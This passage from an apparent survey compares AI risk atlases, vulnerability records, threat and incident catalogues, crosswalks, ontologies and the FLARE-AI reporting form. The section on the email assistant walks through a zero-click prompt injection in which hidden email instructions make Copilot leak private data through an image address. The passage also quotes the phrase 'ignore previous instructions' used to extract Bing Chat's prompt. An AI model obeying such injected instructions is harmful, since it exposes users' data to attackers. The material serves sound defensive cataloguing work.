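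The AI companies cannot issue identifiers for every flaw they find. If an OpenAI model finds a flaw in a Microsoft product, Microsoft issues the identifier because it has the authority to. If the flaw is in a small open-source program whose maintainers lack that authority, OpenAI has to contact them and let them choose who issues the identifier. After 72 hours, OpenAI can issue the identifier and publish the record itself if nobody else has.

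Three days is not long for a volunteer who maintains a program at weekends, and publishing a record before a fix exists could help attackers. The pilot's terms partly address these problems by requiring companies to notify maintainers before publishing, to avoid exposing unfixed faults where possible, and to suggest a repair when they can. The suggested repairs may be the most valuable of these, since maintainers at the July forum already lacked time to fix the faults they knew about.

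People involved in CVE disagree about whether such changes will be enough. CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik told a conference in August that the programme would "find a way to scale". Katie Noble, a member of the programme's board, told another conference that she did not think it could keep up.

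## How one case is linked across the catalogues

The Microsoft 365 Copilot fault has a CVE number, but its record on GCVE links only to Microsoft's notice and Aim Labs' research, not to the matching entry in a risk atlas or threat catalogue. A reader has to search each catalogue separately to find out what kind of AI risk the fault is, how attackers use such faults and whether a similar one has hurt anybody.

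### The email assistant

*AI Risk Atlas* has an entry for prompt injection attacks, which a company can read before anyone finds the problem in a particular product. The online version gives a news example in which a user told Microsoft's Bing Chat to "ignore previous instructions" and got it to reveal its hidden starting prompt (IBM credits the story to an article about a British government warning). The entry gives a company enough reason to be wary of any assistant that reads strangers' emails, but it does not show which assistants are vulnerable.

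In January 2025, Aim Labs found that Copilot was. BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) describes how the attack worked:

1. The attacker sends an email that looks like an ordinary business document. The hidden instructions read like a message to a person, so Microsoft's filter misses them.
2. The worker later asks Copilot a related question, and Copilot retrieves the email as background.
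3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts private data into the web address of an image.
4. The worker's browser tries to load the image, which sends the data to the attacker.

Each type of record covers a different part of this:

| Record | Entry for this case | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| Risk atlas | Prompt injection attack (IBM) | Definition; why it matters; where it arises; similar entries in other lists |
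| Flaw report | Aim Labs' private report to Microsoft | Typically the product, steps to reproduce the fault, evidence and plans for publication |
| Vulnerability database | CVE-2025-32711 | Product; one-sentence summary; type of weakness; severity; known exploitation |
| Threat catalogue | Prompt injection (ATLAS technique AML.T0051) | Attacker's aim; maturity; safeguards; case studies |
| Incident catalogue | An incident, if someone's data leaks | Date; who used the system; who was harmed; the AI's role; news reports |

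The CVE record does not explain the trick with the image, so a security team that wants to recognise the attack needs the research or a threat catalogue. ATLAS has a very similar case study. According to PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, researchers at the security company Zenity built a customer service agent modelled on one at the consultancy McKinsey. The agent read incoming email, and the researchers showed that prompt injections could make it leak data. The case study describes the method in detail, with 14 steps and 12 techniques, but it gives no CVE number and does not identify which products on the market have the weakness.

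ATLAS's technique numbers are more useful for linking cases that look different. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts told people's AI assistants to remember the company as a trusted source. They arrived through a web link instead of an email, and nobody was stealing files. But Microsoft labelled the practice with the ATLAS number for prompt injection, so a team that had prepared for the email attack could see that some of the same defences might help.

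No attacker is known to have stolen data through the Copilot fault. If one had, the AI Incident Database could have recorded an incident. The database holds the BleepingComputer story as report 5307, and under its editors' current rules a fault with no known victims would normally be an issue rather than an incident. The distinction is not always clear. Its *Microsoft 365 Copilot* page also lists Incident 1218, another fault, which allegedly let people read files without leaving a trace in the audit log and is an incident only if weakened record-keeping counts as a harm.

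The OECD's automated monitor classed a similar fault as an incident on weaker grounds. According to the AI-written explanation in OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), someone had exploited the fault before Microsoft patched it, so the harm was real. But the summary on the same page describes only what the fault allowed attackers to do, and credits the security company Varonis with discovering it. The explanation may describe a possible attack as an actual one. The summary includes the fault's CVE number, so a reader can check the vulnerability record for evidence of exploitation.

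The BleepingComputer story also gives a CVE number, so a reader can get from the AI Incident Database to the right CVE record, but not back again.

### The hiring tool

Amazon's hiring tool has far fewer records. IBM's atlas has an entry for data bias, which covers historical and societal biases in training data. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 37. The case has no threat entry or CVE record because it involved no attacker or security breach.

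As a result, nobody has recorded the kind of technical detail that security researchers routinely record. Another employer worried about its own hiring software could learn from the atlas entry that biased training data can lead to discrimination, and from the incident record that this reportedly happened at Amazon. Neither includes a way to test for it. AVID could hold a repeatable test for bias, but outsiders could not test a tool that Amazon used internally.

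The two cases also became public in different ways. Microsoft published the Copilot record itself, as software companies routinely do after fixing a fault, while the public learned about the hiring tool from Reuters. If Reuters had never found out, there would be no Incident 37, but the atlas entry on data bias would be the same.

### Sorting different catalogues by the same categories

The simplest way to link a risk atlas to an incident catalogue is to sort both by one taxonomy, as MIT's labels for the AI Incident Database do. Someone reading about unfair discrimination in the risk repository can then find the hiring tool case and other incidents with the same label.

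Shared labels already link the catalogues on a large scale, but they link groups rather than individual entries. Suppose the repository has 150 entries on unfair discrimination and the database has 200 incidents with that label. In most of the 30,000 possible pairs, the risk and the incident would have little to do with each other. An entry about speech recognition that fails for some accents would share a label with Amazon's hiring tool, although the causes and remedies are different.

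Forcing each case into one category also loses information. The Copilot fault could go under MIT's subdomain for loss of privacy or the one for security weaknesses and attacks. Whichever the coder chooses, someone who searches only the other will miss it.

### Crosswalks between lists

A crosswalk records which categories in different catalogues correspond, without changing the categories themselves. IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus is the most developed example here. Vejsbjerg and colleagues present it as a way to unify several risk frameworks. In November 2025 it held 556 risks from IBM, MIT, NIST, the security group OWASP and others. IBM keeps the matches in simple tables, using a published standard for such mappings.

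There are five kinds of match. The examples come from IBM's guide for programmers:

| Match | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The categories mean the same thing | IBM's "impact on the environment" and NIST's "environmental impacts" |
| Close | They are similar enough to use interchangeably for some purposes | IBM's "toxic output" and NIST's "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content" |
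| Broad | The other category is wider | From IBM's "evasion attack", which subtly alters an input to fool a model, to NIST's "information security" |
| Narrow | The other category is narrower | From NIST's "dangerous, violent, or hateful content" to IBM's "harmful code generation" |
| Related | There is some other connection | IBM's "toxic output" and MIT's "exposure to toxic content" |

IBM's entry for toxic output has no exact match in NIST's list but has two close ones, because NIST separates violent and hateful material from obscene and abusive material. A company that has used IBM's list and now has to report against NIST's would need to check both entries. It would also have to consider problems missing from IBM's entry, such as advice on self-harm.

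The entry's 11 matches labelled "related" vary much more in how closely they fit. One is MIT's "exposure to toxic content", which is nearly the same thing as toxic output. Another is MIT's "post-deployment" category, which is linked to 41 of IBM's risks.

To see how much information this loses, suppose someone knows which MIT categories a risk belongs to and wants to find it in IBM's atlas. Adding one category at a time narrows the search like this:

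| MIT categories | IBM risks that match all of them |
|---|---|
| Post-deployment | 41 |
| ...and caused by an AI system | 16 |
| ...and no clear statement of intent | 3: toxic output, copyright infringement and impact on the environment |
| ...and exposure to toxic content | 1: toxic output |

The risks left after matching on the three categories about causes have almost nothing in common. "Exposure to toxic content" alone would have cut the list to two risks, toxic output and harmful output. A program that treated all related matches as equally informative would miss this difference.

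The 41 post-deployment risks include both prompt injection and data bias, so the email assistant and the hiring tool fall into the same group. IBM itself files data bias under training data, where the problem begins. The link to "post-deployment" presumably reflects when it harms people. Both classifications are reasonable, but a company that relied on the link to decide when to look for bias would start too late.

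Following one match after another is also risky. IBM's "toxic output" is a close match for NIST's category of dangerous, violent or hateful content. That category is a close match for "dangerous or violent content" in a list from the AI governance company Credo AI. But IBM's entry and Credo AI's are only related, since a model's output can be profane without inciting violence. After three or four matches, the first and last entries may have little to do with each other, even if each match is sound.

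Some matches are doubtful even without a chain. IBM's entry for harmful code generation includes code that unintentionally affects other systems, so a script that accidentally deletes a company's files would fit it. The match with NIST's list implies that such a script is a kind of violent or hateful content, which is hard to accept.

Anyone can install the crosswalk software and look up a risk. IBM also provides an example of how to generate a crosswalk between two further taxonomies. *AI Risk Atlas* explains how IBM stores the matches but reports no test of whether independent specialists would choose the same ones, so it is unclear whether the matches are right.

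### Ontologies

A crosswalk can record that two categories are similar, but not that one thing caused another or that a particular group suffered as a result. A formal *ontology* can record both. It defines kinds of things and the relationships they can have, in a form that software can read.

Golpayegani and colleagues built the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) and the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), which work together. AIRO supplies 56 general concepts, such as AI system, risk and vulnerability, and relationships such as "has risk". VAIR adds 402 more specific terms. The team drew on the EU AI Act first and used ISO's standards where the Act left something undefined.

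AIRO distinguishes several of the field's terms and shows how they relate. Hazards and threats are both "risk sources", things that can give rise to a risk. A "consequence" is the direct outcome, and an "impact" is the effect of that outcome on people, society or the environment. Golpayegani and colleagues added "impact" to make up for ISO's focus on organisations.

To try out the ontologies, they modelled two incidents from AIAAIC and one invented case. One of the incidents, AIAAIC0756, concerns a face-recognition check that Uber used to make sure that the registered driver was the one using an account. If the software failed to recognise someone twice in a row, the driver could lose the contract with Uber and the licence to drive for hire. Drivers from ethnic minorities reported being wrongly locked out. The table sets out roughly how AIRO's concepts apply to this case and to the Copilot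 fault:

| Concept | Uber's driver check | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Confirm a driver's identity | Answer questions about a worker's mail and files |
| People subject to the system | Drivers | Workers, and others whose data is in the files |
| Risk source | Poor recognition of some groups' faces (a hazard) | Hidden instructions from a stranger (a threat) |
| Consequence | The system rejects the right driver | Private data leaves the company |
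| Impact | The driver loses work | People lose privacy, if anyone carries out the attack |

A program can use such a description to answer questions that it could not answer from a crosswalk, such as which face-recognition systems have led to people losing their jobs. Golpayegani and colleagues also wrote rules that check whether a system is "high-risk" under the AI Act, based on five things: its field of use, its purpose, its capability, its users and the people subject to it. Uber's check probably qualifies because it affects people's terms of work, and a hiring tool would qualify too. An ordinary office assistant probably would not, even with a fault that Microsoft gave a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10, because the Act classifies systems by their use rather than by their faults.

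An ontology can still lose detail when many cases share one term. VAIR has 118 terms for a system's purpose but only five for impacts and four for consequences. Two different injuries could therefore have the same label unless someone adds more specific terms, which the design allows. VAIR also retains some purposes that legislators removed from drafts of the Act's high-risk list, so a use can appear in the vocabulary without being high-risk under the law.

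A bigger practical obstacle is the amount of information each description needs. Golpayegani and colleagues annotated their cases by hand and deliberately chose incidents with detailed documentation. Most news stories would leave many of the ontology's fields blank. For example, a journalist may not know whether a tool failed because of its training data or because of how managers used it.

Of 63 works that cite the original AIRO paper, 22 reuse the ontology, and IBM built on it for Risk Atlas Nexus. Of 58 works that cite the VAIR paper, 8 reuse VAIR. This is good evidence that other researchers and companies can work with the ontologies, but it doesn't show that two people would describe the same incident in the same way. Golpayegani and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the ontologies on only a few illustrative cases.

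### One form for several catalogues

Taxonomies, crosswalks and ontologies mostly link records after people have written them. Longpre and colleagues want to link them from the start by letting someone who finds a flaw describe it once and send the description to everyone who needs it. Their system, FLARE-AI, accepts reports of flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents.

Its definitions are deliberately broad. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An incident is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. If a chatbot gives legal advice against its maker's policy, that could be an incident even if the advice was good. For most incident catalogues, an entry would also need to show who was harmed.

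Before designing the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing ones. Here are seven of them, with FLARE-AI for comparison:

| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports? | Process for sharing reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security faults | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | No | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
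| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | Yes |

(The CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University, helps researchers and software companies handle vulnerabilities that affect several products.)

The 12 forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only 3 allowed anonymous reports, while 8 belonged to organisations with some process for coordinating with others. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both.

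A longer form does not always collect more kinds of information. The ATLAS form has 53 fields and covers 19 of the survey's categories, while the OECD's proposed form has 29 fields and covers 21. Most forms also lack details that developers need to fix a problem. A company may offer one model through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products, and the flaw may appear in only one of them. Most forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

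Longpre and colleagues then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI companies, incident databases, security agencies and universities. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted detail, so the form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, with questions that appear only when relevant.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form stops the normal process and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing or sending such material as evidence can be illegal. The other two answers determine whether the report concerns a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard.

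Aim Labs would have answered no to the question about harm and yes to the one about bad intent, which points to a vulnerability report. Two careful people might give different answers about intent for the hiring tool. It reportedly did harm, and nobody seems to have intended it. But the question is whether someone with bad intent *could* use the flaw, and an employer who wanted to discriminate could use a biased tool to conceal that intent.

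Once the form is complete, FLARE-AI suggests recipients, and the person chooses who gets the report. For the Copilot fault, these might include Microsoft, the CERT Coordination Center and OpenAI, whose models Copilot uses. The software converts the report into each recipient's preferred format and sends it through a direct connection or by email. It is designed to give developers the full technical details and incident databases only public information. That would have suited the Copilot fault, which Aim Labs kept secret until Microsoft had fixed it. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy by default, which makes it a less attractive target for anyone looking for unfixed flaws.

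Conversion can lose information as well. A vulnerability database may record only the technical fault and not the people it harmed, and recipients may sort harms by different taxonomies. Mistakes also spread more easily, because a doubtful answer in a FLARE-AI report could reach every catalogue instead of just one, as it would with separate forms. For example, one sample report describes how a researcher extracted part of the internal workings of two OpenAI models. It lists the method of discovery as testing but marks the case as a real-world incident that has done harm. This is defensible if taking OpenAI's trade secrets is itself a harm, though other catalogues might class the case as a vulnerability.

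The evidence for FLARE-AI comes from early prototypes. Security researchers used them to report real flaws they had already found, and Longpre and colleagues fixed the problems that came up, such as ambiguous terms and questions with no option for "unknown". Several of the organisations that advised on the design have committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether people report more flaws this way and whether recipients deal with them faster. FLARE-AI does not prepare reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office, so a company with a legal duty to report an incident would still have to do that separately.

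## What comparisons of risk lists with recorded harms have found

When a risk list and an incident catalogue use the same categories, researchers can check whether the risks people name resemble the harms on record. Five recent studies have made this comparison or a similar one. In all five, the recorded harms come mainly from the news, so a mismatch may mean that the list is incomplete, that news coverage is uneven, or both.

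### What developers and researchers warn about

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that AI developers name with those in the MIT repository and with the harms in the AI Incident Database. The developers' warnings came from model cards, the pages where developers describe their models on the site Hugging Face. Of the 461,181 model cards on the site in July 2024, only 64,116 had a section on risks, and developers had left the standard template unfilled in 52,983 of those.

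The language model GPT-4o found 37,401 mentions of risks in the 9,668 cards that had real content. It then sorted these mentions and 869 incidents into MIT's seven domains. Human coders had already labeled the 967 entries in the repository at the time. In a sample of 50 risks from the cards, GPT-4o's category matched a human's for 84%.

The first row of the table joins two domains, and its figure for the repository is what remains after the other rows.

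| Domain | Developers' warnings | MIT repository | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity; system failures | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

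Relative to how often each appears in the incidents, developers write a lot about bias and technical faults and very little about malicious use. Fraud and manipulation alone make up 15% of the incidents. The model card for one video generator lists "outputs realistic faces" as a risk, which is accurate but omits that someone might use such faces to defraud people, as happened to Canadian immigrants who lost thousands of dollars to deepfake videos.

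Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers overlook malicious use too. The evidence for this is weaker, because the gap between 17% and 22% is small and journalists like stories about deepfake scams. Researchers also write about socioeconomic and environmental harms far out of proportion to the recorded incidents. Rao and colleagues consider this forward-looking, because such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news. They may be right, but the figures would look the same if researchers were worrying too much about them.

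Another weakness of the developers' percentages is that they include copies. The 9,668 cards contained only 2,672 different risk sections, partly because people who adapt an existing model often reuse its card. If one developer warns about bias and 500 others copy the warning, it counts 501 times. The percentages may also leave out risks that companies record only internally.

### What companies tell investors

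Companies listed in the United States have to tell investors about important risks in their filings with the securities regulator, the SEC. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used these filings to check whether companies had warned about a type of AI harm before it happened.

Researchers combined records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's incident monitor into 9,001 incidents, and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to assign each incident to one of the 24 risk subdomains in MIT's AI Risk Repository and to label the filings' passages about AI in the same way. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had published filings both before and after the event.

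Two incidents from November 2024 show how the matching works. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. The filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already named the risk type that fits the chatbot's message, and they named it again afterwards, so that incident is "covered". They named nothing that fits the harm to the Turkish sites, so that one is "missed". The full results were:

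| | Risk type named before the incident | Not named before |
|---|---|---|
| **Named afterwards** | Covered: 845 (44.5%) | Eventually disclosed: 99 (5.2%) |
| **Not named afterwards** | Dropped: 7 (0.4%) | Missed: 950 (50.0%) |

Filings named the risk type for 67% of "system failures" (errors, breakdowns and security attacks) but only 2% of "social system harms" (disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and the concentration of power).

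Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms that someone can make them pay for. A driver injured by a faulty car can sue, but no one person has an obvious claim when the quality of public debate declines. This explanation is plausible, though the study measured what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them.

Since the results might depend on how finely MIT divides up risks, the researchers repeated the matching with looser rules:

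| What counts as a match | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk type (24 types) | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Same domain (7 domains) | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm at all | 26% | 20% | 33% |

The overall figure holds up fairly well under the looser rule, which requires filings to name only the same domain, but the 98% does not. MIT puts false information and damage to the information ecosystem in one domain, so a warning that a chatbot may be inaccurate also counts as a warning about the state of public knowledge. Allmendinger and colleagues reasonably think this is too generous. But filings missed social harms more often than system failures under every rule, and that finding is more reliable than the exact 2%.

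Two language models also checked 94 of the covered incidents. Each classified the filing as describing the right kind of harm in 89 of them, but many of the descriptions were vague. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as covering Bing Chat's hallucinations. The method can also miss relevant warnings, because it uses only sentences that mention AI and the sentences next to them. If a company warned about disinformation on its platform without mentioning AI, the warning would not count.

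The matched incidents also differ from the rest. Malicious use accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, largely because many malicious-use records don't name a company that provided or deployed the AI. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. OpenAI is absent because it was not listed, although the records link it to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

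Disclosure has improved, with filings missing 68% of the incidents from 2022 but only 26% of those from the first half of 2026. However, companies do not seem to have learned mainly from their own failures. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions on which a company began to name a risk type, and only 6% came within a year after the company had an incident of that type. Most companies started after the release of ChatGPT, whether or not they had had incidents themselves. Disclosure of social system harms barely improved, and filings still missed 96% of those from 2024 onwards.

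### Whether filings mention the event itself

A company can warn investors about a type of harm every year without telling them that it has happened. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) looked for disclosures of actual incidents. They started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and matched 307 to 21 US-listed companies. Most of the others involved private companies, organisations they could not identify with confidence, or no named organisation. For each matched incident, they searched the company's main filings from the following 12 months.

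The filings specifically described only four incidents (1.3%). For another three, they mentioned a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, without properly describing the event. For 278, they had only general language about the same technology or the same kind of harm, and for 22 they had nothing relevant.

Most of the disclosed cases had cost the company money or brought it legal trouble. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing its business of buying and selling homes by algorithm, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring its robotaxi company, Cruise. Seven cases are too few to show whether companies disclose severe incidents more often than minor ones.

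Chincholikar and Chawla checked their search by reading all the relevant filings for 40 of the undisclosed incidents, and found nothing they had missed. The category for legal consequences is less reliable, because a second coder classified all three cases differently, but the number of incidents with any real disclosure is still between five and seven.

The two studies of filings seem to disagree, since one finds a match for half of the incidents and the other for about 2%. However, they measure different things. When Allmendinger and colleagues looked for companies that had reported the incident itself, they found 1.7%, which is close to Chincholikar and Chawla's figure. The table puts the results of both studies in order:

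| What the filings must contain | Incidents with a match | Study |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the event | 1.3% | Chincholikar and Chawla |
| The event or its legal consequences | 2.3% | Chincholikar and Chawla |
| At least the same technology and the same kind of harm | 30% | Chincholikar and Chawla |
| The same risk type | 50% | Allmendinger and colleagues |
| The same domain of risk | 58% | Allmendinger and colleagues |
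| Any AI harm | 74% | Allmendinger and colleagues |
| At least the same technology or the same kind of harm | 93% | Chincholikar and Chawla |

The rows use different samples, so they are not strictly comparable. But someone could truthfully say that companies disclose 1% or 93% of AI incidents, depending on what counts as disclosure. None of these figures shows that a company broke the law, because a harm can be serious for its victims without being important to investors.

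### What companies want outsiders to report

Many AI vendors publish policies on the faults that outsiders may report, sometimes for a reward. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* compares these policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The incidents involved 47 of the 264 vendors in the study.

Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. Several large vendors focused heavily on model theft and inputs designed to fool a model, which together accounted for fewer than 10% of the incidents. Policies tended to lag behind research. In 2016, academics published the first attack that copies a model by querying it, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

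The mismatch doesn't show that vendors are ignoring the harms. Reward programmes suit faults that an engineer can reproduce and repair. OpenAI excludes misleading output from its programme because no single repair would fix it, and provides a separate channel for reports about AI behaviour. A low number of security incidents could even mean that the programmes work, since a fault that a company fixes quietly never reaches the news. Vendors would therefore be wrong to divide their effort in proportion to recorded incidents.

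The comparison is also rough because it sets the overall mix of policies against the overall mix of incidents, without checking each incident against the policy of the company involved. The study attributes 47% of incidents to toxic content and false information, which seems to be an error because the two broader domains that contain them add up to only 41%.

### What organisations do afterwards

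*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) compared recommended safeguards with what organisations and authorities reportedly did after an incident. The comparison started from an MIT taxonomy based on 831 safeguards from 13 published frameworks. A language model, GPT-5-mini, read one news article for each of 9,705 entries in the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, and found responses in about 6,900 of them.

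Many of the responses did not fit the taxonomy well, so the researchers added nine subcategories, including switching off a feature, legal action, compensation and denial. The new subcategories account for 37% of the labels in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and 42% in the OECD's monitor. About four in five of the classified entries have at least one of the new labels.

Frameworks written to prevent failures unsurprisingly leave out the lawsuits that can follow. A company that used such a framework as its emergency plan would find little about what to do if a court ordered it to withdraw a product.

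The exact percentages deserve less weight, partly because some of the new subcategories overlap with old ones. Switching off a feature, for example, could arguably have gone under MIT's "incident response and recovery". For the AI Incident Database, the model read the first report linked to each incident, and that report may have appeared long before any lawsuit or repair. Lawsuits are also much more visible than a company's internal fixes. In a check of 375 extracted statements, 87% were faithful to the article. The study does not test whether any response worked, or whether an organisation did what it had promised.

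### Why a count is not a likelihood

Fraud and manipulation make up 15% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues studied. They would make up the same share of the harm AI does only if every kind of harm were equally likely to enter the database.

Suppose that in one year chatbots harm 1,000 people by giving bad medical advice, and an incident catalogue records 1% of these cases. Robotaxis injure 100 people, and the catalogue records half of these cases.

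| | Bad medical advice | Robotaxi injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Real events | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share recorded | 1% | 50% |
| Records in the catalogue | 10 | 50 |
| Times people used the system | 100 million conversations | 1 million rides |
| Harm per million uses | 10 | 100 |

The catalogue has 50 entries for robotaxi injuries and 10 for harm from medical advice, although harm from medical advice is ten times as common. Yet one ride is ten times as likely to hurt someone as one conversation. A health ministry might care most about the total number of victims, and a passenger about the danger of a single ride, but the catalogue's counts don't measure either.

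The relationship between the numbers is simple:

records = uses × rate of harm per use × share recorded

The rate of harm is the number of recorded cases divided by both the number of uses and the share of cases recorded. For medical advice, that is 10 ÷ (100 million × 0.01), or 10 cases per million conversations. Changes in the number of recorded cases over time are ambiguous because the share recorded can change too. If growing interest among journalists in medical chatbots raised that share from 1% to 2%, the catalogue would show twice as many cases even though no more people had been harmed.

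A share as low as 1% is plausible, because a case can drop out at several points. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists five conditions for a harm to reach a public database: someone has to detect it, recognise that AI was responsible, keep a record, and pass the record to someone who reports it, and the report has to be added to the database. If half the cases at each stage got through, only about 3% would reach the database.

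Some harms are much less likely to be recorded than others. The same paper gives the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. In the AIAAIC data that *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) examines, 424 incidents are from the United States and 53 are from China. Differences in reporting are a more likely explanation for this gap than the United States having eight times as much harm.

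Some people's experiences hardly appear in incident databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children, and none of its records contains a child's own account. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), people may conceal unauthorised use of AI at work or in academia, so such use can be common but seldom recorded.

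Counting news reports instead of incidents does not help, because the number of reports depends partly on when contributors stop adding them. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that one prolific contributor often submits many of the reports on an incident in the AI Incident Database. One such contributor said they stopped when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

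### What data would be needed

To turn counts into rates, researchers would need to know how much people use each kind of system and what share of the resulting harms gets recorded. AI companies have much of the information on use, such as how many conversations their chatbots have, but they don't always know what people do with the answers.

Data on use would not be enough, because use and reporting change together. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to compare an index of incidents with the growth of AI use, people report more incidents as AI attracts more attention, which can make greater use appear to cause more harm. Once AI has become routine, the press may lose interest and the count may fall.

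The best way to estimate the share of cases a catalogue records is to count every case in one place and check how many the catalogue contains. Suppose a hospital checks 20,000 notes written by an AI transcription system and finds 40 invented facts, 36 of which doctors had corrected before saving the notes. The system makes such an error once in 500 notes, and an error gets into a patient's record once in 5,000. If a public catalogue contains one of the four uncorrected cases, the share recorded at this hospital is 25%. Four cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but audits at 100 hospitals could provide one.

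*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of data, including logs of errors that people catch in time, and suggests getting it directly from the organisations that use AI. For example, an estimated 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife are reported, so 910 records mean about 1,000 collisions.

When nobody knows what share of events is recorded, the total can only be estimated as a range. If the share could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, then 50 records could represent between 100 and 5,000 events. More records would not narrow this fiftyfold range, but a better estimate of the share would.

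### What the counts can still show

Some conclusions do not depend on the share of harms that gets recorded. One well-documented case is enough to show that a type of harm can happen, and that a list without it is incomplete. The incident involving the Turkish news sites reveals a gap in Alphabet's filings, however many similar cases there were. Counts also give a minimum, so if a catalogue has 50 genuine and separate robotaxi injuries, at least 50 occurred.

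Trends can be informative if reporting has stayed roughly the same. If a city requires robotaxi companies to report every injury, and monthly injuries jump from 5 to 20 after a software update while the number of rides stays the same, there is good reason to suspect the update. The same jump in a catalogue based on news stories might only mean that a newspaper had started investigating.

Incident records can also help people compare how serious harms are. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is too little data to estimate the probabilities of AI harms, so it puts levels of severity in order without giving each an exact value. Using labelled incidents from AIAAIC, it concludes that political and physical harms need the most urgent attention. The ranking of harms stayed stable in tests that changed the order of severity or added errors to the labels. But those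 tests cannot correct for cases that AIAAIC never received, so a harm that mostly goes unreported could still rank too low.
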